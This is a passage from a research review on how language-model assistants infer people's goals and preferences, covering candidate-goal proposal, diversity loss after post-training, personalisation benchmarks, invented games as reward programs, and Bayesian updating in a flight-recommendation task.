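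Bad proposals also do more harm when the system compares only a few candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a proposer that completed any stack on the table instead of focusing on the latest move. Accuracy fell by a quarter with two candidates and by about a tenth with fifty.

In one scenario the word was "chump", and the researchers chose moves that made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and the model with two candidates did no better. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth step, despite also starting with a low prior for such an uncommon word. The evidence was by then strong enough to overcome the low prior, but it couldn't raise the probability of a word that wasn't on the list.

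People were also more willing to guess uncommon words than their frequency in ordinary text would suggest. The models matched people's guesses much better after the researchers flattened the word frequencies, which made rare words less rare. If the same is true of goals, a model that proposes goals in proportion to how often people write about them will suggest too few unusual ones.

### Whether post-training makes the list narrower

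The language models in working assistants have gone through post-training, in which developers train a pretrained model to give helpful answers. Developers usually have the model imitate example answers and then learn from judgements of which of two answers is better. If post-training makes a model's answers more alike, it will also make the model less likely to propose rare goals.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the change stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions and training data. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering kept 38 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34 per cent. Versions that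 skipped the imitation and preference stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, kept 93 per cent on average. On prompts about contested values, which are probably closer to personal goals than the coding or mathematics tasks are, the reasoning version kept 22 per cent.

Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers, which an assistant is better off without. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of programming problems. Guesses about a stranger's goals cannot be checked this way, and an odd one may turn out to be right.

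Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to the people who judge the answers. They tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, so a model trained on their choices learns to give typical answers. The Olmo results suggest that this is only part of the cause. Before either version had learned from preferences, training on example answers removed 62 per cent of the original diversity in the reasoning version and 38 per cent in the direct version. The preference stage then removed another 4 and 23 per cent, respectively.

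Combining models may also do little to avoid the narrowing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' responses to the same request were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, so a second model may add few new candidates. Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of post-training from other causes.

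The original study's comparison with unrelated requests makes the models look more repetitive than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

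Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The rest mentioned 36 other things, most of them very rarely. Seven responses compared time to a book. By the sampling formula, an idea that rare has about a 17 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 20 independent responses.

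A narrow list isn't necessarily bad. People have compared time to a river for a very long time, and neither research group had a reliable sample of people's own metaphors for comparison. If nearly all residents wanted their cupboards shut, a list made up mostly of goals with shut cupboards would fairly reflect their wishes, but it would still fail a resident who wanted hers open.

### Asking for more candidates

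Changing how the software picks tokens has not helped much. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one, allowing a higher temperature. 61 per cent of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in their reasoning models, and diversity did not recover. They conclude that sampling from a finished model cannot solve the problem by itself, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from removing one feature.

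Rewording the request has a modest effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the obvious metaphor or to write as a poet with startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about 35 per cent of classifiable responses, down from 48 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more responses were unclassifiable. An assistant told to think of unusual goals might likewise propose the common ones less often without proposing many more distinct goals.

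Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. In the metaphor experiment, models offered several metaphors unprompted in 132 of the 750 responses. Of the 37 things that models compared time to, 26 appeared only in those responses. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, likewise has the model write several responses with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A goal-inference system could skip the random pick and compare everything on the list.

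The stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested how many of the possible answers to simple questions a model could list. When asked plainly for all the answers, GPT-4o found 67 per cent of them in lists of up to 20 and 90 per cent in lists of up to 50. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, it found 56 and 69 per cent. A single answer covered 6 per cent on average, so these questions had far fewer answers than there are goals a resident might have. But the results suggest that an assistant should ask its model for fifty goals in one reply before paying for thousands of separate samples.

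### Proposals that use the evidence

A defender of candidate lists can reply that the assistant can propose goals after seeing what the resident does or hearing what she says, so it doesn't need to think of every rare goal in advance. The $p$ in the formula is then the probability of proposing her goal given that evidence. Suppose her goal has a prior of one in a thousand, and she leaves the door open four nights in a row. If each night multiplies the goal's odds by four, its probability rises to about 20 per cent. If the model proposes goals in proportion to their updated probabilities, her goal has a 99 per cent chance of appearing among 20 samples, up from 2 per cent before the evidence.

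This is a strong reply, and GOOD already works this way, since it writes new candidates after every exchange. But if nothing in the conversation made a one-in-a-thousand goal more likely to appear, ten new proposals in each of thirty rounds would have only a 26 per cent chance of including it, so nearly all the improvement has to come from the evidence.

However, the calculation assumes that the proposer takes full account of the evidence. The model that missed "chump" also based its proposals on what it saw, but it proposed whatever words the latest moves resembled, and those were more common words. A language model should do better, because it can read the whole conversation and knows far more about people than a spelling model does. It will probably do best when the behaviour makes the goal almost obvious, as an open cupboard door does. If the resident sighs when she walks into the kitchen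 because she can't see her blue plates, the sigh is evidence too, but it would suggest many other complaints first.

Two related systems have a language model write the hypotheses for each new situation and leave the inference to a separate program. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a model read a description of a scene, such as a maze with several coloured gems, and list the goals a player might have. Their program gives every listed goal the same prior, so a goal held by one person in a million starts at 10 per cent if it is on a list of ten. However, the program cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list, and Ying and colleagues generated only one list for each scene. That was reasonable for their scenes, where the description made the options clear, but a household assistant would not have a description of everything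 the resident might want.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to predictions about sporting events. The hardest experiment added considerations that members of the public had thought of, and the system still matched human judgements better than a language model alone did. This supports the reply in cases where somebody states the new consideration. But at each stage the system generates several candidates and passes on only the one that scores best, so the final program can't reason about anything that this candidate left out.

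A system can also propose the right goal too early. GOOD removes candidates that keep losing comparisons, and the goal of leaving the door open might lose several before the resident has done anything to support it. The model would then have to propose it again later. If no goal on the list explains her behaviour, that is a clear signal to look for new ones. Ma and colleagues' earlier system checked for this by including a person with no stated goal. The signal is much weaker if a common goal explains her behaviour nearly as well as the true one does. For example, an assistant could attribute a door left open every morning to forgetfulness, keep the goal of having everything shut, and add nothing to its list.

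## Are rare, personal and new goals covered better than before?

Unusual goals are the least likely to reach the candidate list, but goals can be unusual for different reasons.

A rare goal is one that few people have, such as a beekeeper's wish to keep one worktop clear in August for jars of honey. A helper who knew about the bees might still guess it. An idiosyncratic goal is one that nobody could predict from what they know about the person, even if many people share it. For example, a professional baker may want sliced supermarket bread at home. A novel goal is absent from past text. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Presumably nobody had written about that goal when he thought of it, but now that people have, a language model can learn it like any other.

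The resident's wish to keep the cupboard door open is probably rare and personal but not new, since somebody must have written about leaving a cupboard open for a cat.

### Better than what?

If the assistant used to choose from a closed list of goals that omitted the open door, that goal had a prior probability of zero. Any positive probability, even one in a billion, is therefore an improvement.

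The comparison is less favourable if the old list included the open door and gave every goal the same probability. A flat prior over $n$ goals gives each of them $1/n$. If a language model gives a goal probability $p$, its advantage over the flat prior, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1/n} = \log_2(np)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below $1/n$. The table shows the result for a list of 1,000 goals, with the bits converted into nights of the clear habit at 1.2 bits a night.

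| Model's probability for the goal | Advantage over a flat prior (bits) | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | +6.6 | 5 to 6 nights shorter |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | −3.3 | about 3 nights longer |
| 1 in a million | −10.0 | about 8 nights longer |

Even a perfectly calibrated model can't raise some goals above the flat prior's probability of $1/n$ without lowering others below it. Suppose 90 per cent of households want everything shut, and the other 10 per cent divide evenly among the remaining 999 goals. A model that matched these proportions would give the common goal an advantage of 9.8 bits over the flat prior and each of the others a disadvantage of 3.3 bits. The average household gains 8.5 bits, but every household with an unusual goal is worse off. Post-training may add to the loss if it makes a model's guesses about goals more alike, as it does with other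 answers.

The flat prior isn't a practical alternative when the space of goals is large, though. Over a million goals, it gives each one a probability of one in a million. A goal that the language model also gives a probability of one in a million is no harder to find with the model's prior, while the flat prior makes common goals take as long to find as strange ones. Somebody also has to list the candidate goals, and a designer who thought to include the open door among a thousand candidates had already done most of the searching needed to find it.

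Language models cover the goals that designers left out better than a closed list does, though perhaps only slightly. Researchers have to measure how well the models' priors suit people with unusual goals. Most of the available tests measure how well a model guesses a preference after seeing some evidence, which mixes the prior with the model's ability to update it.

### Preferences that go against a stereotype

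*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing idiosyncratic goals, with a set of simulated conversations. The researchers used GPT-5 to create 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. Some of each user's preferences fit a stereotype about people like her, some go against one, and some are neutral. To check the first two labels, they showed GPT-5 a preference by itself, had it guess what sort of person would hold it, and compared the guess with the user. A preference therefore counts as anti-stereotypical if it leads GPT-5 to guess wrongly about the user who holds it. It needn't be rare, as the baker's taste in bread shows.

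The users rarely state their preferences outright. For example, one asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to reveal what she eats. Each preference comes up in a conversation of two to six turns, and the researchers joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with unrelated math and coding added. At the end, the user asks a question to which the preference is relevant, and the model chooses among four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user.

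Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: GPT-5-Chat, two smaller GPT-5 models, two versions of GPT-4.1, and o4-mini. Pooled over all six, accuracy was 48.9 per cent for stereotypical preferences, 41.6 per cent for neutral ones and 33.0 per cent for anti-stereotypical ones. Random guessing among four options gives 25 per cent.

GPT-5 wrote all these preferences, so a model of that kind could express them all. The multiple-choice questions also include the right answer, so the model doesn't have to generate it. The drop of 16 points must therefore have a cause other than the models being unable to represent the goals. Jiang and colleagues think the models rely on what people of a certain type usually want and give too little weight to what this user did. Forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, since cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 brought no significant improvement.

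There are other possible explanations. GPT-5 also wrote the hints, and may have made them fainter for unusual preferences. Or the models may have attributed the user's preferences to someone else. The data deliberately includes hypothetical examples and messages by other people, which a chatbot shouldn't mistake for the user's own views. Models were only 17.5 per cent accurate at telling other people's preferences from the user's. If an email mentions a taste that seems out of character for the user, a model may reasonably attribute it to somebody else, which would be an error in the human model.

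Even an ideal learner would show some gap, since a passing mention in an email is weak evidence for an improbable preference. The designers also gave the users many anti-stereotypical preferences, perhaps more than real people have, so a prior that suited the real population would do badly here. The result is good evidence that people with atypical preferences get worse service, but weaker evidence that the models weigh what they read incorrectly, because nobody measured how strongly the emails indicated those preferences. It also doesn't settle the comparison with a flat prior, which would require testing a system that read the same emails without any assumptions about what such people tend to like.

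The scores may also be too high. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar test with 100 simulated users and asked the same questions in two formats. Models scored far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing when they chose among four answers. When they saw one answer and had to say whether it suited the user, most scored much closer to chance, which was 50 per cent. Guo and colleagues suspect that models sometimes pick the answer that looks different from the other three, which requires no knowledge of the user. For example, if the user dislikes seafood, three of the answers may be seafood dishes.

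In the third format, the models wrote their own answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best when the user had stated her preference outright and clearly worse when she had only hinted at it over several conversations. The other models' scores varied less, apparently because they made little use of preferences in any form. Scores also fell when a model had to apply a preference to a new area, such as inferring from someone's choice of cruelty-free cosmetics that she might like eco-friendly cleaning products. An assistant in the resident's kitchen would have to do this constantly, since no history of past requests covers everything in a house.

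Training helps, at least on simulated users. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,000 questions about users who did not appear in the test. It answered 53.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 45.6 per cent for GPT-5-Chat. A version that kept a summary of the user, about 2,000 tokens long, instead of rereading the whole history reached 55.2 per cent. The lead over GPT-5-Chat was larger on free answers, but this may be partly because the small model learned to suit GPT-5-Chat's scoring, which was used in both training and the final test.

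A small trained model beat a much larger one, which suggests that the larger model's failures had little to do with which preferences it could express. But the main results show only the overall improvement, not the improvement for each type of preference, so the users who defied stereotypes may have gained a lot or hardly at all. The training users also came from the same process as the test users, so the small model could have improved by learning that people in this data often defy expectations. That would help real people only if they defy expectations about as often.

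The simulated users also limit what the test can establish about idiosyncrasy. GPT-5 generated all of them, including anything surprising about them, and real people probably have preferences that it would never generate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) avoids this problem by taking its users and correct answers from public records of real people's decisions.

### Tests where stereotypes can't help

*APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping), by Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), randomizes the link between simulated users' traits and their preferences. Each user has a trait that affects how she writes, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden preference about the style of the answers she gets, such as wanting them to be persuasive. Each run draws a new link, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuading them in the next.

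In symbols, $a_u$ lists a user's traits as $+1$ (she has the trait), $-1$ (she has its opposite) or $0$ (neither), and her preferences are

$$p_u = C\,a_u$$

where $C$ is the random link. The entries of $C$ average zero, so any style is as likely to please a user as to annoy her. A system that ignores the user's history therefore scores zero on average, whatever style it uses and whatever biases the judge has. A system that relies on stereotypes gains nothing from them either, since they are right and wrong equally often.

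The researchers had good reason to guard against biased judges. In one trial, they told the model Qwen-3.5-27B to act as though it knew the user well but gave it no information about her. A language model judge raised the model's personalisation score from 0.81 to 1.78.

Spohn and colleagues compared several ways of adapting answers to a user. Their router is a small classifier, trained on 4,000 simulated users, that reads a new user's prompts, predicts which style she wants, and adds an instruction such as "be persuasive". Their retrieval methods find the three training users who seem most similar to her and show the model what those three liked. Their oracle, which serves as an upper limit, gives the model the user's strongest preference directly. They scored every adapted answer against an ordinary one from the same model and counted the users for whom each method won or lost. The table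 gives the results for Qwen-3.5-27B.

| Method | Conversations per user | Wins for each loss | Share won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2 | about 1.16 | 54% |
| Router | 1 | 1.52 | 60% |
| Router | 2 | 1.79 | 64% |
| Router | 4 | 2.21 | 69% |
| Oracle | 2 | 2.88 | 74% |

Even the oracle lost about a quarter of the decided comparisons, partly because short factual questions leave little room for style and partly because the ordinary answer sometimes suited the user by chance. The router did well relative to that limit. It learned preferences that no stereotype could have predicted, and it improved steadily as it saw more of each user's writing. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the router won 1.40 comparisons for each loss, while retrieval did no better than an ordinary answer.

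However, all the users in a run follow the same random rule, and the router learned it from thousands of other users. With only 500 training users, its ratio fell from 1.79 to 1.23. So the test measures whether a system can learn an unfamiliar pattern in a population, which is easier than discovering that one person is an exception. If a user broke the pattern, the router would give her the wrong style no matter how long she kept talking, because her history contains only her prompts, not her reactions to answers.

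The test also returns to a closed list of ten style principles, which the researchers fixed in advance and every method knew. The router did much better with a shorter list, winning 4.61 comparisons for each loss when there were two traits and two principles instead of ten of each. Some of the difference arises because a shorter list makes the task easier for any method, but the oracle's ratio fell less steeply as the list grew, from 5.22 to 2.88. If ten possible styles already cause this much confusion, we can infer little from the results about a kitchen where the resident might want anything.

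*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took the links between people and preferences from psychology instead of drawing them at random. The models tested had to infer a simulated user's personality from ordinary conversations, such as ones about her job, and then choose the kind of emotional support that tends to suit that personality. Methods for personalising models mostly relied on superficial similarity between the user's past messages and her new request, and they did not reliably learn how personality relates to preference. But the correct answer in this test is whatever suits a typical person with that personality, so a system with an excellent prior over types of people could get full marks and still not know how to support someone who doesn't fit her type.

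### People the model knows little about

An assistant usually has to act before it has much evidence about its user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5, three facts about each of 150 simulated people. The models then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the person or describing their flat. Another model judged every claim about the person and found that the three facts did not support 35 to 49 per cent of them, depending on which model made the claims. The rate was 27 per cent for the most concrete task and 59 per cent for the most imaginative. The judge classed most of the unsupported claims as inventions and only about a quarter as stereotypes.

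The models made unsupported claims less often about people who defy stereotypes (37.0 per cent) than about people who fit one (44.8 per cent), and the difference had the same direction in all 12 models. The models may be a little more careful when the facts don't form a familiar pattern. The lower rate doesn't mean that they understood these people better, because the judge counted claims without support whether or not they happened to be true.

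Giving the model a person's own words instead of a description of her seems to help. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) measured how often seven models treated people as more alike than they are. The average rate was 66 per cent with a profile of each person and 44 per cent with a dialogue, against a human baseline of 50 per cent. A check on 80 conversations between real people and chatbots ranked the models it covered in the same order. A profile that says where someone comes from brings in the model's associations with that place, while her own sentences give the model other information to use.

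But adapting to users who say little can make responses worse. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared responses adapted to a user's profile with unadapted ones. The adapted responses won about 63 per cent of the time for expressive users and 61 per cent for critical users, but only 38 to 44 per cent for users who were lenient, silent or responded only lightly. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose adapted responses won more often than not in every group, from 57 per cent for light responders to 72 per cent for critical users.

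That is encouraging for newer models, since an assistant that helps a quiet user more than it harms them is an advance. It also fits the earlier worry about what people leave unsaid. Most of these assistants would have done better not to guess for users like the resident who reopens her cupboard without saying anything.

### How much real people differ

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret because nobody has a list of what they want, and some of it concerns their attributes rather than their goals. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how well Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, could guess people's country, gender and age from their real chat histories. The model did well on country overall, but it mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons, and it identified nobody over 45 correctly.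 In its stated reasons, it often took technical topics as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. An assistant that guesses what a woman wants partly from who it thinks she is would often be wrong about who she is.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked at preferences more directly. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. For each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked the models by that person's votes alone and compared this with the ranking from everybody's votes.

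They did this with two standard methods. Elo ratings, which come from chess, change a little after each vote. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a strength $\beta$ and finds the strengths that best explain all the votes at once, taking the probability that $a$ beats $b$ to be

$$\frac{\beta_a}{\beta_a + \beta_b}$$

The average correlation between a person's ranking of models and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that most people can learn little from a single leaderboard about which model they would prefer.

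This probably overstates how much people differ. There were 20 models, and each vote compares two of them, so a person with 25 votes saw each model two or three times on average. With so few votes, even someone with exactly average tastes would produce a fairly random ranking. The two methods also got very different answers from the same data, which is suspicious. Splitting one person's votes in half and comparing the two resulting rankings would be a useful check. If they agree no better than that person's ranking agrees with the leaderboard, there is no sign of a personal preference.

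Some of the variation seems to be real. The researchers trained a network on 97 of the users to predict a person's ranking from the topics and style of their questions, then tested it on the other 18. Its error was lower than that of predicting the average, by 35 per cent with Elo and 12 per cent with Bradley–Terry. Pure noise would not be predictable in this way. But the researchers chose the design of each network by its results on the same 18 people, so the improvement is likely to be smaller for anyone else.

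If a person's topics and style predict what she prefers, that preference isn't idiosyncratic. Idiosyncratic preferences would be in the remaining prediction error, mixed with noise, and 25 votes are too few to separate the two. The votes also record which answers people liked, and liking a chatbot's prose is very different from having a goal for a kitchen.

### Goals that people have just invented

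The best evidence on novel goals comes from games. Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other toys, and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into short programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score, so it is a reward function in the sense used here.

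People built their games largely from familiar parts. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. When the researchers counted the structures in the programs without distinguishing between objects, the five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, but 63 of the 126 structures appeared only once. One person's game, which involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, used two structures that no other game contained.

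The familiar parts support the case for language models. If a new goal rearranges things that people have often written about, a model can express it without having seen it before. The structures that appeared only once weaken that case. There were 63 of them, making up about 12 per cent of all occurrences, which implies roughly 525 occurrences in total, or five or six per game. Good-Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, uses the share of occurrences that are one-offs to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. By that estimate, about one in eight parts of the next person's game would be missing from all the previous games. If the parts were independent, around half of all new games would contain at least one such part.

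A list of goals drawn from the first 98 games would therefore leave out something in about half of the games that came next. A language model has been trained on descriptions of far more than 98 games, so it would presumably encounter something new much less often. These structures are also new only relative to the other games, and some have surely appeared in print.

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games. It learned to tell the human games from scrambled versions of them, then searched for high-scoring games of many different kinds. A hundred people rated a selection. They rated invented games of the same general kind as some human game about as highly as the human ones on all seven measures, including how fun and how human-like they were. They found invented games of a kind not found among the human games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. Games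 that the program scored highly also tended to be rated less creative, which the researchers take as a sign that it favours typical games. Although the program isn't a language model, it seems to share language models' tendency to favour what is most common in their training data.

A description of a game was not always enough to score it. The researchers left out six games whose descriptions were unclear or incomplete and two that were too complex to model. They also say it isn't obvious how to turn an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, into a program. A language model might handle these cases better by judging outcomes directly, though relying on its judgement carries risks.

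None of this tests whether a system can infer a new goal from what somebody does. The program generated games rather than inferring them, and the tests with simulated users relied on preferences written by a language model or on styles chosen beforehand. Davidson and colleagues suggest using programs like theirs as a prior for inferring people's goals, and they already have much of the data an experiment would need. They recorded 382 stretches of people exploring the room and playing, and they know which game each person had in mind. An experimenter could show a language model the first minute of play, ask it what the player was trying to do, and compare its answer with the player's own description. This would require new players, because descriptions of the original games have been in print since 2024 and the model may have been trained on them.

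## Does the system change its guess when a person's behaviour contradicts it?

A poor prior does limited harm if the system learns from what the person does. Suppose an assistant starts by assigning a one-in-a-million chance to a resident wanting the cupboard door left open. If the resident clearly makes a habit of leaving it open, the assistant will stop shutting it after 16 or 17 nights, provided it counts all the evidence. If it counts a tenth of each night's evidence, it needs about 165 nights, and if it counts none, it never stops. The tests on unusual preferences mostly scored a model's final answer, so they could not separate a bad first guess from a failure to revise it. An experiment can separate the two by giving the model evidence in steps and checking its guess after each one.

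A system built on a language model can revise its guesses in two ways. With explicit updating, the system keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, and ordinary software applies Bayes' rule after each observation. With in-context updating, the model reads the conversation so far and answers, so any revision happens inside the network.

Explicit updating weights each observation by Bayes' rule, but it works only if the list of candidate goals includes the true one and the model of human behaviour is sound. Updating in context doesn't need a list, but the language model may give the evidence too much or too little weight. Some systems combine the two approaches. GOOD, for example, keeps an explicit list but uses a language model to compare the candidates.

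### Learning a traveller's preferences from her choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared updating in context with exact Bayesian updating. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one she chose. It never sees her preferences directly. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the flight with the highest reward:

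$$r(o;\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

Here $\phi_j(o)$ is the value of feature $j$ for flight $o$, and $\theta_j$ is the user's weight on that feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user prefers low values. There are 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

A single choice can be misleading evidence of a user's preferences. Suppose a user has a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and zero on every other feature. A flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.9 scores −0.65, while one with price 0.5 and duration 0.1 scores −0.55. She chooses the more expensive flight even though price matters most to her.

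The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with equal probability on all 624 reward functions and, after each choice, eliminates those under which the user would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight with the highest average score across the remaining functions. Even this program can't be right every time, because identifying a user's reward function takes about nine bits of information, and five choices among three flights provide at most eight.

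After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights. They also had 720 people play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after one round (%) | Correct after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
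| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B was still at 37 per cent after thirty rounds, so it wasn't just learning slowly. Neither telling it to reason step by step nor replacing the flight descriptions with numbers made much difference. The version without post-training did no better, so post-training doesn't seem to have caused the failure.

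Qiu and colleagues then looked at users whose preferences were far from the model's prior. They prompted Gemma 2 9B for a user's preferences before showing it any choices, and measured how far each user's weights lay from the average of its answers. Each unit of distance, on a scale that ran up to about 2, lowered accuracy after five rounds by about 10 points. In one example, the model kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already ruled out. This is direct evidence that an unfavourable prior can cause errors that later evidence doesn't correct. But it comes from one small model, and the prior inferred from a model's answers may differ from the one it uses.

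Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models initially predicted these choices well, and better than those of simulated users, but didn't improve. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most travellers do want cheap flights, so the rule works for them, but it doesn't help with a traveller who wants a long, expensive flight. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those of a real participant, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to around 60 per cent.

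### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Some of the models' errors came after they had inferred the user's preferences, when they chose which flight to recommend. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a five-point scale, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. For Gemma 2 9B, the calculated flight was right 48 per cent of the time, while the model's own recommendations were right 37 per cent of the time. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 57 and 51 per cent. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the user's preferences in the prompt, Gemma's own recommendations were still right only 38 per cent of the time. A kitchen assistant with the same fault could correctly report that the resident likes the door open and still shut it.

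The model still does the updating in this calculation, by reading the conversation, and the outside formula only turns its beliefs into a choice, so this isn't explicit updating. In the flight task, only the Bayesian Assistant updates explicitly. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* gives better evidence on explicit updating with goals that a model proposed, because the method's success depended heavily on the planner's scoring.

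### Training a model on an ideal learner's guesses

Qiu and colleagues next fine-tuned three of the smaller models, that is, trained them further on examples of the task. They trained one version of each model to imitate an oracle that always recommended the flight the user would choose, and another to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The training data consisted of 6,240 conversations, ten for each possible user.

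The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds. Neither version had any training on hotels or shopping.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights (%) | Hotels (%) | Web shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 76 | 66 | 73 |

Training a model to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, worked better than training it to imitate an oracle that was always right. A likely reason is that the oracle's first recommendation relies on information that isn't in the conversation, so copying it teaches a model little about using evidence. The Bayesian Assistant recommends what the evidence so far supports. A version of Gemma trained on an oracle with random errors reached only 45 per cent, so mistakes alone don't explain the benefit.

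After training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers, Gemma did about as well for unexpected users as for expected ones, though its score still depended on the teacher's prior. It scored 76 per cent when the teacher had a uniform prior, which matched the simulated users, 71 per cent when the prior came from Gemma itself, and 66 per cent when that prior was reversed. All three scores are far above the 37 per cent Gemma reached before training, so a model can learn to update from a teacher whose expectations are wrong.

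The shopping result is the most relevant to the kitchen. Shoppers wanted things like a machine-washable shirt or a twin bed with drawers, and the range of possible preferences was too large for the researchers to build a Bayesian Assistant. A skill learned on four numbers carried over to products described in words, but the transferred skill still fell short of the 84 per cent that Gemma reached when the researchers trained it on shopping directly. The shoppers also gave far more feedback than most people would, naming the product they preferred after every round.

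The trained models had limits even on flights. Some sets of flights reveal much more about a person's preferences than others, for example when two flights differ only in price. Untrained Gemma did not respond to this difference. The trained version learned more from more informative choices up to a point, then levelled off. The argument that identifying a rare goal takes only a few extra bits of evidence assumes that the system uses every bit, but this model seems to lose some when the evidence is strongest.

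### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the same fine-tuned models do this. Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen, from the original team, took part. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

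The researchers measured the models' beliefs with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activity inside a network. For each feature of a flight, a probe estimated the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant would give to the five possible weights. After four rounds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's estimate and the Bayesian Assistant's actual beliefs was 0.25 for the model trained on that assistant and 0.40 for the model trained on correct answers. A uniform guess scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the untrained model did about as badly.

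A belief that a probe can read may still have no influence on the recommendation. To check, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations that strongly supported one preference, such as a liking for short flights. They then blended this average into the model's activity while it processed a different conversation. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. Averaged over these two kinds of case, the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant responded correctly 77 per cent of the time. The version trained on correct answers scored 52 per cent, and a model that never changed its recommendation would score 50.

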